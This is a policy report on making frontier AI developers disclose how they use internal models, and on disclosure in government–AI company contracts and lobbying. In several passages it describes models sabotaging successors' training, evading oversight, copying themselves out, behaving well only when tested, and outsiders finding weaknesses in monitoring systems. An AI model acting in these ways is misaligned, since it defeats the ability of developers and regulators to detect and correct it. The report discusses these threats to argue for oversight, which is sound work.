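Internal models are riskier than public ones in some respects. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the filters that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. Internal models may also have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the company's code. Most importantly, they help to build their successors. A model that a rogue employee has tampered with, or that has acquired goals its developer did not intend, could poison the next model's training data or corrupt the code that trains it. Delaney and colleagues warn that such sabotage could compound over generations and be hard to detect. If a company reports on a model only when it releases it, the model will already have done most of its work on its successors.

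Tying reports to a model's release has the advantage that everyone can tell when a release has happened. Inside a company, a model changes constantly through short-lived variants and experiments, so there may be no obvious day to file a report. Any rule that covers internal use needs another way to set the date.

### Duties in California, New York, Illinois, the EU and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose text Delaney and colleagues call substantially identical, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the AI Act. In China, companies' duties come mainly from the 2023 interim measures on generative AI services.

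| Rule | What the developer discloses | To whom and when | What it may withhold | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A framework for managing catastrophic risk, a report on each new model, and summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use | The framework and model reports go to the public. The internal-use summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Redactions from public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must justify them where it safely can | Covered explicitly |
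| New York, RAISE | A similar framework and similar internal-use summaries | The framework goes to the public, and the quarterly summaries go to the state | Necessary redactions from the framework. The summaries are confidential | Covered explicitly |
| EU code of practice | A model report on risks, safeguards, security and how the developer has used the model | The European AI Office, before the model goes on the EU market, with later updates | The full report is not public | Arguably covered |
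| China, 2023 interim measures | A security assessment and a filing. Inspectors can also ask about training data, labelling rules and how the algorithm works | Regulators, around the launch of a public service and during inspections | Officials must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential | Not covered if the developer offers no service to the public in China |

A model used only inside a company has no release date to trigger disclosure, so California and New York require disclosures on a regular schedule. Their laws also require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the developer's oversight. Before using a model "extensively internally", developers must review whether their safeguards are adequate.

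But the states let the developer decide most of the content. Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer that writes an undemanding plan and follows it has complied. California's emergency office also receives summaries of the assessments, but the law does not specify what a summary must include about a model's abilities, its tasks or the people who can use it.

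Another gap is that SB 53's framework and internal-use duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, even though the law defines a frontier model by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A company with no sales could train a very capable model and use it to build a better one without ever having to send California a summary. Safe Superintelligence, which has not released a model, is the obvious example of a company that could do this.

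The EU AI Act requires providers to assess risks from developing and using their models, but does not specify whether this covers purely internal use. The code of practice goes further by defining "use" to include use by the signatory. It also requires the model report to describe any part the model plays in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Signatories must also guard against a model sabotaging their work or copying itself out of their systems. A company that never puts a model on the European market could still argue that it does not have to produce a report. Developers that do not sign the code must demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means.

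China's filing rules, whose test questions and pass rates are public, concern what a service might tell its users. Inspectors can ask probing questions about training data. But a Chinese developer can use a model for its own research without filing, so China's published rules have the same gap as the US government's framework. Chinese authorities may learn about such models in other ways.

Illinois has enacted a third state law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

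### Deciding which facts to ask for

The laws don't specify what companies must disclose, so researchers have made their own proposals. The most specific list comes from an April 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, which also broadens the definition of an internal model. Most earlier writers meant a model available only inside the company. The paper includes any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Under this definition, a developer would still have to explain what a model does inside the company after releasing it.

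| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | What outsiders could learn | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, scores on tests of AI research ability, and the share of computing that goes to internal models | How fast internal progress is, and whether there has been a jump | Rivals learn its plans and may speed up their own |
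| Usage | The tasks, how long models run without human steering, and how many changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews | How large an internal accident could become | It reveals workflows, and high autonomy may draw regulators' attention |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems, attempts to defeat them, and results from tests for misalignment | Whether the safeguards are likely to hold | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade them |
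| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how the developer would respond to worrying behaviour | Who controls the models, and whether staff can raise an alarm | Weak procedures become embarrassing |

The paper ranks four of these items first because they would probably be useful without burdening companies much. A developer would explain which worrying behaviours it monitors for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, and what safeguards it has. It would also disclose what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method. The last item is probably the hardest to answer with reassuring generalities. If the proportion fell from 90 percent to 20 percent in a year, readers could tell without seeing the company's code that people were doing less of the checking.

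Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish a high-level account of most items and give the details to regulators or to trusted evaluators such as METR. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to a chapter in a system card, because a company publishes a system card only when it releases a model, and the card may leave out internal work unconnected with that model.

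They let developers decide what to make public and what to keep private until the risks of disclosure are clearer. This is practical, but the developers choosing who sees the information are also the ones with the most to hide. They also concede that a report is hard to verify without access to the models and the systems around them, and that a developer could understate its risks. But they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record could count against a company whose claims later proved false, although this depends on someone finding out.

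### Risk reports that argue a case

The IAPS guide asks for something more demanding than a list of facts. A developer would write a "safety case", meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that its internal use of a model is acceptably safe. The guide considers two sources of danger, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses it. For each of them, the developer would discuss three things:

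- Means: whether the model or the employee could do serious harm without being caught.
- Motive: whether either is inclined to try.
- Opportunity: whether permissions, monitoring and other controls leave room to do it.

Some of the three arguments will hold for longer than others. A developer can say today that its model is too weak to sabotage research, but that argument will stop holding as models improve. The argument from controls lasts longer if the developer keeps attacking the controls to find weaknesses. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to matter most in the long run, because a capable model with wide access will have both means and opportunity. Motive is also the hardest to measure, since models sometimes behave well only because they are being tested. The guide suggests putting models in situations where they seem to be unobserved, looking inside them for signs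 of deception, and logging even minor unauthorised actions.

A developer would have to report in two situations. The first is when it judges that an internal system is riskier than anything it has released, because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If the means, motive or opportunity for harm has also grown since the last safety case, the developer must update the case within 14 days. The second is a regular report every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one. Fixing a bug or adding one tool does not require an immediate report. Charnock and colleagues, who discuss this design, would also require a report when models are put to new uses on privileged tasks, even if the developer thinks its existing safety case covers them.

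The guide proposes different audiences for material on the two dangers. Regulators would receive the material on insider threats in a confidential annex, because a description of access controls and staff vetting could help a malicious employee. The material on misbehaving models suits a public summary better, though companies could redact it for safety or to protect intellectual property. They would also need to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read the report. The report should give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain why any listed evidence is missing. Without that explanation, a reader could not tell a deliberate omission from a test that nobody had run.

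The guide's standard of safety is more debatable. The standard is whether internal use adds meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI systems and other tools already create. It doesn't require proof of zero risk, and it focuses on what is different about the internal system. But if competitors release more dangerous models, the baseline rises, and a company can more easily defend the same internal model without making it safer. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry about companies justifying weak governance by pointing to a rival whose governance is weaker.

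### Disclosing how much AI builds AI

Perhaps the most valuable fact a company could reveal about its plans is how much of its AI research is now done by AI. According to the America First Policy Institute, Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of its code in the second quarter of 2026, when its staff each produced eight times as much code as the average before 2025. These are the company's own numbers, and lines of code are a better measure of output than of progress. No general rule requires other developers to publish comparable numbers.

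In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a framework to give the US government a closer view of AI's role in developing new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). ARI had already published a detailed plan of this kind in August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The August plan covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second threshold is based on spending instead of revenue, the plan could apply to a well-funded company that has no products for sale.

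ARI gives three reasons for treating automated research separately from other risks. First, automated research can speed up progress in every dangerous field at once, perhaps faster than regulators can revise their standards. Second, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so governments have a better chance of setting up reporting if they act early. Third, experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will produce runaway acceleration or stall, and the evidence that could settle the question is accumulating inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

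Under ARI's proposal, developers would report every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI borrowed this timetable from the forms that publicly traded American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings would focus on quantities an auditor can check, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person examines. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the AI has replaced, would be supplementary.

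A company would also have to show that its human oversight is meaningful. This means showing that people can intervene before the AI's output enters other research, that the output is slow enough for a supervisor to assess each action, and that the supervisor has enough information to judge it. Employing a reviewer for every system would not be enough if each reviewer had ten seconds to approve a thousand changes.

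ARI's proposed filings would be quarterly, like those the SEC requires of listed companies, but they would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, whereas investors can read the SEC filings. The public would get summaries only of the material on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual report combining data from all developers. Because so few developers would be covered, even combined figures might reveal something about each of them, which could lead the government to keep the report vague. Congress could, however, learn whether automation was accelerating without revealing any company's methods to its competitors.

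Penalties would apply to knowingly false statements and missing records, but never to a truthful disclosure alone. Developers would therefore have one less reason to avoid measuring something awkward. They might still avoid it because what the government learns from a filing could lead to tighter reporting requirements or count against them when officials check whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

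Other proposals differ over audience and timing. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* proposes that companies publish information about trends and risks in automated research, and that Congress legislate transparency about how they manage those risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went beyond reporting in an outline for legislation published on 30 November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. His outline would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before the company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This wait would give a regulator time to read the assessment and object. Under quarterly reporting, work on the successor might be well under way before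 anyone outside the company had read about the model building it.

### Models that never reach the executive order's starting point

The America First Policy Institute treats the same gap as a national security concern. It supports Executive Order 14409 and the June export controls on Anthropic, but argues that both missed the most capable models. The controls named Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to reports the institute cites, a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and faced no controls, so foreign employees barred from the older model might have been free to use a better one.

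The institute offers three remedies:

1. The agencies could interpret the existing voluntary framework to include undisclosed models. The order already lets officials and developers determine whether a model "under development" is covered, though it does not make clear whether this involves access or testing.
2. The president could require leading companies to give agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury access to new covered models, or to models likely to qualify, as soon as they match or surpass the company's best.
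3. Companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their best undisclosed models, either voluntarily or by order. The reports could include test scores, the computing power that these models use, and known vulnerabilities.

The first remedy is the quickest, but a company could decline to take part. Under the second, companies could not decline, but the institute does not identify the legal power the president would use. The third gives officials information but not the models themselves, so officials could not use the models to find and repair weaknesses in government networks.

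All three would use the order's classified cyber benchmark to decide when a duty begins. Benchmark scores are harder to dispute than a company's statement that it does not intend to release a particular version. But a developer cannot know that it has crossed the threshold unless officials test its model or share the benchmark. Since the threshold is the company's own previous best score, steady improvement could also trigger disclosure every few weeks. And a cyber benchmark would miss a model that transformed AI research without being any better at hacking. The institute recommends similar benchmarks for other dangers, such as biological weapons, once those capabilities are advanced enough.

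Its case for urgency depends partly on who works at the companies. It estimates that more than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals and that "perhaps as much as 50%" are unvetted Chinese nationals. The second figure is a guess at the upper limit, and nationality is poor evidence that any individual would steal a model. The argument for visibility does not depend on researchers' nationality, because a hacker, a disgruntled citizen or a misbehaving model could also do damage while the government was unaware that the model existed.

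Under the institute's remedies, a security agency would learn about new capabilities sooner and could use them, but the public would learn no more than it does now.

### What companies publish when they have a choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by Wan and colleagues, is the best numerical measure of what companies publish. It scores developers on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, what the model can do, and how they distribute it and track its use. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in the previous year's edition to 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may reflect changes in the test, since the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, withdrew information about its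 training compute that it had once published.

The index scores each company on its flagship model, so even a perfect score would reveal little about a more capable model the company had not announced. IBM's lead also shows that a company can have exemplary documentation without being one of the few whose plans most worry governments.

Organisations that use the OECD's reporting framework describe their processes instead. The framework grew out of the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Participants answer a common questionnaire on topics such as risk evaluation, security and governance, and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, in 2025. Readers can compare the procedures that participants describe, but publication does not mean that anyone has verified the answers.

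In 2026, METR carried out what Charnock and colleagues describe as the first cross-company assessment of risk from internal deployment, using the strongest in-house models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Four direct competitors let the same outsider examine unreleased models, which weakens the claim that such access is commercially impossible. They took part voluntarily, though, and any of them could refuse next time.

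### Changed conduct or more paperwork

Supporters of disclosure duties expect them to improve companies' behaviour as well as inform people. Companies may take more care if they know someone will read about their procedures, and outsiders may notice faults that staff have missed. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. They also give examples from frontier AI. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards.

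In these examples, the outsiders had access to the systems and tried to break them, so the examples support inspection directly and written reports only indirectly. But people can also find problems by reading reports. Anthropic acknowledged in a risk update that it had accidentally trained Mythos Preview on signals from the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that people monitor for signs of bad intentions. Delaney and colleagues recount that outside researchers cited this and at least one other such incident to argue that the company's processes were inadequate. The disclosure gave critics specific evidence, though their criticism does not prove that the company fixed the problem.

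The opposing charge is that companies will produce documents without changing their behaviour. In September 2026 ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, told Senate leaders that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. SB 53 gives some support to this charge because it lets companies set the standard they report against. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer under pressure to publish might avoid examining its own practices too closely, so that it has nothing unfavourable to disclose.

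*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends SB 53 on more modest grounds. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench bad rules and those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 would ease the dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that later laws can rest on better evidence. A company's report could serve that purpose even if the company changed nothing, provided the information was accurate and someone in government used it.

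The accuracy of companies' disclosures depends on verification, which the Carnegie paper treats as unfinished. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also leaves basic questions open, including how detailed a company's framework should be and which companies the policies should cover. A year after the legislature passed SB 53, sympathetic observers were still discussing how to make it work. Some of the paper's contributors now have a stake in the subject. One author has since joined the California office that receives the companies' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

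The examples so far don't show that disclosure changed companies' conduct. Showing that would require a case in which a company delayed a model, limited access to it or added a safeguard because it would otherwise have had to report something bad. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before deploying Mythos Preview widely inside the company, and Amodei said in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Both are changes in conduct, if the company's account is right. But Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's own decision, and a company that takes such steps may be more willing to write about them.

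The objection that disclosure laws only produce paperwork is therefore strongest against a law that only collects summaries, and weaker against one that lets someone inspect the company's records and test its models. ARI's blueprint calls for government examiners to do both, because a test can show that a model crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, and records can show that the developer never ran the test itself.

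Congress has several disclosure proposals to choose from. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under that bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), covered developers would publish safety plans and reports on new models, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department. The bill would add some of the checking that SB 53 lacks, but it would also override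 some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

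## Agreements and lobbying between governments and AI companies

Laws such as SB 53 require AI companies to describe their models, and freedom-of-information law requires governments to release their records. But when a government and a company make an agreement, each can cite the other's interests as a reason to keep it secret. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when a lawsuit forced the Pentagon to release its contracts with four AI developers in 2026, officials blacked out the newest items they were buying, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

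| Bargain | What the company gets | What the government gets | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence contracts | Revenue and knowledge of military needs | Models, engineers and advice | The company's name and a maximum value |
| Chip export licences | Permission to sell abroad | Control over who gets chips, and sometimes money | General rules, plus whatever the parties announce |
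| Foreign data-centre deals | Sites, power and capital | Compute for the host, and conditions on its use for the chips' home country | The size of the site and the investment |
| Voluntary accords | Goodwill, and perhaps lighter regulation | Promises without legislation | The text, if the parties release it |
| Lobbying over draft laws | A say in the rules | Expertise and ready-made wording | Total spending and the subjects discussed |

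US law keeps individual export licence applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing them is in the national interest. In August 2025, President Trump confirmed a Financial Times report that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licences, a condition nobody could have worked out from the published export rules.

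Data-centre deals are easier to notice because governments like to announce them. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. But readers of such an announcement can't infer from a campus's size who may rent its chips or what would lead the US government to stop shipments. An ally worried about an American "kill switch" would need to know what would stop shipments before relying on a similar deal.

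### The Pentagon's 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, reported in March 2026 that the office had committed only $2 million to OpenAI. He also described a $3.5 million contract to train Cyber Command in OpenAI's tools, which only logged-in users of the federal procurement database could see. The government's procurement records, the main public source on its contracts, also contained two false $1 awards to OpenAI, which a security researcher had inserted and then reported to an inspector general.

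The Intercept's lawsuit produced more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to brief the military on their models, forecast the risks of future ones, and comment on the department's strategy for adopting frontier AI. In return, the department could tell them about its missions and its plans for using AI. The companies were therefore advising the military on a strategy that would determine how much it bought from them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that letting developers report on the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest.

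### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's contract broke down over permitted uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept this language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. The president then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, which allowed the Defense Department to exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' work.

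Anthropic considered the two uses unsafe. The Pentagon argued that once it buys a technology it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a vendor should not decide how the armed forces operate. A voter could reasonably agree with either side, and would want to read the clauses before deciding.

Much of what the public knows about the terms emerged from the dispute between the two sides. Anthropic named its two exceptions in public statements, and its lawsuits brought the department's reasoning into court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she found the entire justification was a four-page memo, which Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The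 memo assumed that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after deployment, a claim the government later abandoned.

In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation, by two votes to one, under a procurement law that defines supply chain risk more broadly. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority accepted two pieces of evidence: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had warned the department that a potential operation would break its terms. The majority concluded that the exclusion followed from the refused contract term and had nothing to do with Anthropic's advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The two courts had the same underlying facts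 and record, so making the record public did not settle the question of motive. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

Even the number of forbidden uses is in dispute. Anthropic has written that it was concerned only about its two exceptions. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He may have been describing terms from before Anthropic loosened them, or reading the autonomous-weapons ban very broadly. The full contract would show which uses were forbidden.

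Outsiders also could not check how the military had used Claude. It isn't clear that Anthropic could either, and a ban on certain uses is hard to enforce if the supplier cannot see how its product is used. Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. The Intercept reports that he said he did not know.

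### The clauses OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. A day later it published several clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and it added stronger ones on 2 March.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Refused an "all lawful uses" term | Accepted "all lawful purposes" |
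| Autonomous weapons | A ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" | The system may not independently direct weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | A ban on "mass surveillance of Americans" | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Company's means of control | Contract terms and the model's training, with no access after deployment | Cloud-only deployment, OpenAI's own filters, cleared staff, and the option to terminate |
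| How the public learned of the terms | Company statements and court rulings | A company post, then a news outlet's lawsuit |

OpenAI's weapons clause forbids only what some other rule already forbids. If department policy stopped requiring human control in some situation, the clause as written would stop requiring it too. OpenAI says this could not happen because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today. The published text does cite one directive by date, but it gives no date for "law, regulation, or Department policy." Other parts of the contract might specify one. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which a cloud-only deal doesn't allow. That does constrain drones, but it would not prevent a model in the cloud from suggesting targets to an officer.

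As first published, the surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The March addition bars deliberate tracking of Americans and covers personal data that the government buys from commercial sellers. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for collection that officials consider incidental. OpenAI presents the change as a clarification and does not credit its critics, but they had been able to argue about the actual wording, which was not possible with Anthropic's two short descriptions.

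The same update reported the department's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. The Cyber Command contract that Poulson found was active at the time. The assurance may still have been accurate, because Cyber Command is a separate organisation from the NSA, although one officer has led both. But a reader who knew about the contract would have understood the assurance more narrowly.

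Six months later, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported on a version of the contract that OpenAI had not chosen to publish. It described "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work that would have "minimal refusal rates". The outlet had asked only for final contracts, and the document was not marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then told the reporters hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. Both statements may well be true, and the lawyer's retracted confirmation is weak evidence against them, but neither party supplied the final text.

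The amendment of 27 February also lets OpenAI engineers work inside combat commands, and it includes a "System Oversight" section that the government redacted completely. OpenAI's argument that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's depends on such oversight. The documents The Intercept has received about Google and xAI contain no such section, though the outlet was still waiting for their classified-network agreements. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has since signed similar deals with Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection.

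### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's official term for AI. Its text is public, unlike the framework for testing models before release. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, use an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

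If an auditor or board committee finds serious problems, the accord does not require the company to report them to a regulator or the public. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and a few days later he chose a head for a new Super Intelligence Force. That official may learn much from the companies if they choose to cooperate. Outsiders can read the promises but have no regular way to check whether a company has kept them.

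Earlier promises went further in this respect. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) states that fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and that Apple joined them a year later. Those commitments included publicly reporting their systems' capabilities and limits. They were no more enforceable than the accord, but the public could at least have noticed if a company failed to report.

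### Draft laws and political money

Companies publish some of what they want from legislators. A policy blueprint, such as the one OpenAI issued in June 2026, lists requests the company is willing to defend in public. The exact wording a company offers to legislators is more informative. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which included a provision overriding some state laws, became public through a leak. Otherwise, voters might not have seen that provision until a member of Congress introduced it as their own.

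Leaks have also shown how an executive order changed. On 22 May 2026 Politico published a draft of the June order on frontier AI that gave the government 90 days with a new model, while the signed version allowed 30. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who says that Trump delayed signing after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. Comparing the two texts shows that someone won a shorter period, but not who it was or what argument they used.

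American lobbying law requires companies and lobbying firms to report every quarter how much they spent or earned, which bills and subjects they lobbied on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They need not disclose which side they took, which officials they met or what wording they proposed. The law also exempts communications required by a federal contract. Much of the strategic advice that companies give under the Pentagon contracts may therefore never appear in a lobbying report, even though it could influence policy more than a meeting with a senator would.

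Political spending is easier to trace when it goes through a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums but must name its donors. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports regulation. The public knows about this gift because Anthropic chose to announce it, as non-profits of this type generally do not have to name their donors.

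### What a prospectus tells investors

Anthropic has disclosed more about its resources to investors than any AI law would have required. A company that offers shares to the American public must describe its business and its risks, and can be liable for material misstatements. Before Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, its prospectus disclosed a commitment to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing as saying that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also notes that the founders keep control through a special class of share. The filing therefore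 covers the substance of a strategy, including aims, resources and decision rules.

The prospectus also describes the dispute with the Pentagon and the June export controls as events that could recur and damage the business. But it puts government contracts at less than 1 percent of annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. Securities rules require companies to file contracts that are material to investors, with some redactions allowed. A contract that small can be immaterial to investors even if it governs what an army may do with the model. Developers that have never sold shares to the public don't have to file a prospectus at all.

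### Making the terms public

Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that helped The Intercept sue, says the public deserves to know the constraints on the Pentagon's use of AI. The most direct remedy would be to publish the clauses on permitted and forbidden uses when the parties sign a contract. Governments could also keep a register of AI contracts, publish statistics on chip export licences, and record any legislative text companies supply to officials.

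Negotiators have a fair objection to publishing use restrictions. If the Pentagon publicly concedes something to one supplier, every other supplier will ask for it, so the Pentagon may stop making concessions. Public positions can also harden, and the government cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason to distrust the company. Publishing only after signing would address the second concern but not the first. OpenAI's experience suggests that the first is manageable, since it published its clauses, asked the Pentagon to offer other developers the same terms, and still got stronger wording two days later. But that was one contract with a supplier the Pentagon badly wanted, and a smaller company might have had less success.

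The other objection is that published terms expose operations. An enemy who knows what a model will refuse to do could plan around the refusal. This is a good reason to withhold filter settings, mission details and the names of units, but not a ban on spying on Americans, because knowing about that ban would not help a foreign army. OpenAI's post shows that a company can publish clauses about use without revealing a mission. Narrow restrictions on particular battlefield tasks are harder cases, because the clause itself might disclose a tactic. A congressional committee could read those clauses in private, with a public note that they exist.

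A contract register would need to include little secret information. It could list each agreement and amendment, the money actually committed, the date of signature, and whether the agreement contains use restrictions or an oversight section. A register that also marked the final version of each agreement would have quickly settled the argument over "minimal refusal rates", provided its entries were more reliable than those in the present database.

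Licence statistics are harder to publish safely, because so few companies sell advanced chips that a quarterly total for one country might reveal a single firm's sales. Officials could delay the figures or combine those for several countries. They could also publish the kinds of conditions they attach to licences, such as payments to the government or limits on resale, without naming the licence holder.

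A disclosure rule for legislative drafts might push companies to give their wording over the phone. Officials also need frank technical advice, some of which will be clumsy or wrong. A narrower rule would require a bill's sponsor to attach any text a company had supplied when introducing the bill. Companies could still influence the bill through conversation, but they could no longer draft a law in private and have it introduced under someone else's name.

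## When disclosure harms security

The Pentagon redacted its AI contracts partly on military grounds, and the administration says that publishing its framework for testing models would endanger national security. Officials and companies that withhold parts of an AI strategy for such reasons rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument with four premises:

1. Frontier AI gives whoever leads in it a security advantage.
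2. Information about it helps adversaries copy the technology, attack it or plan around it.
3. The harm from this exceeds whatever others gain by knowing.
4. No partial disclosure would avoid the harm and keep the benefit.

If all four hold for a piece of information, its holder should keep it secret. But the last three can be true of one piece of information and false of another. For example, showing that it would be disastrous to publish a model's weights does not show that the rules for deciding who may use the model should also be secret.

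### How long an advantage lasts

The first premise is the easiest to accept. In the joint American and British tests of July 2026, leading closed models exploited software flaws that the Chinese model Kimi K3 could not. Hackers also seem to think the technology is worth stealing, since Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in September that they increasingly target model weights and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

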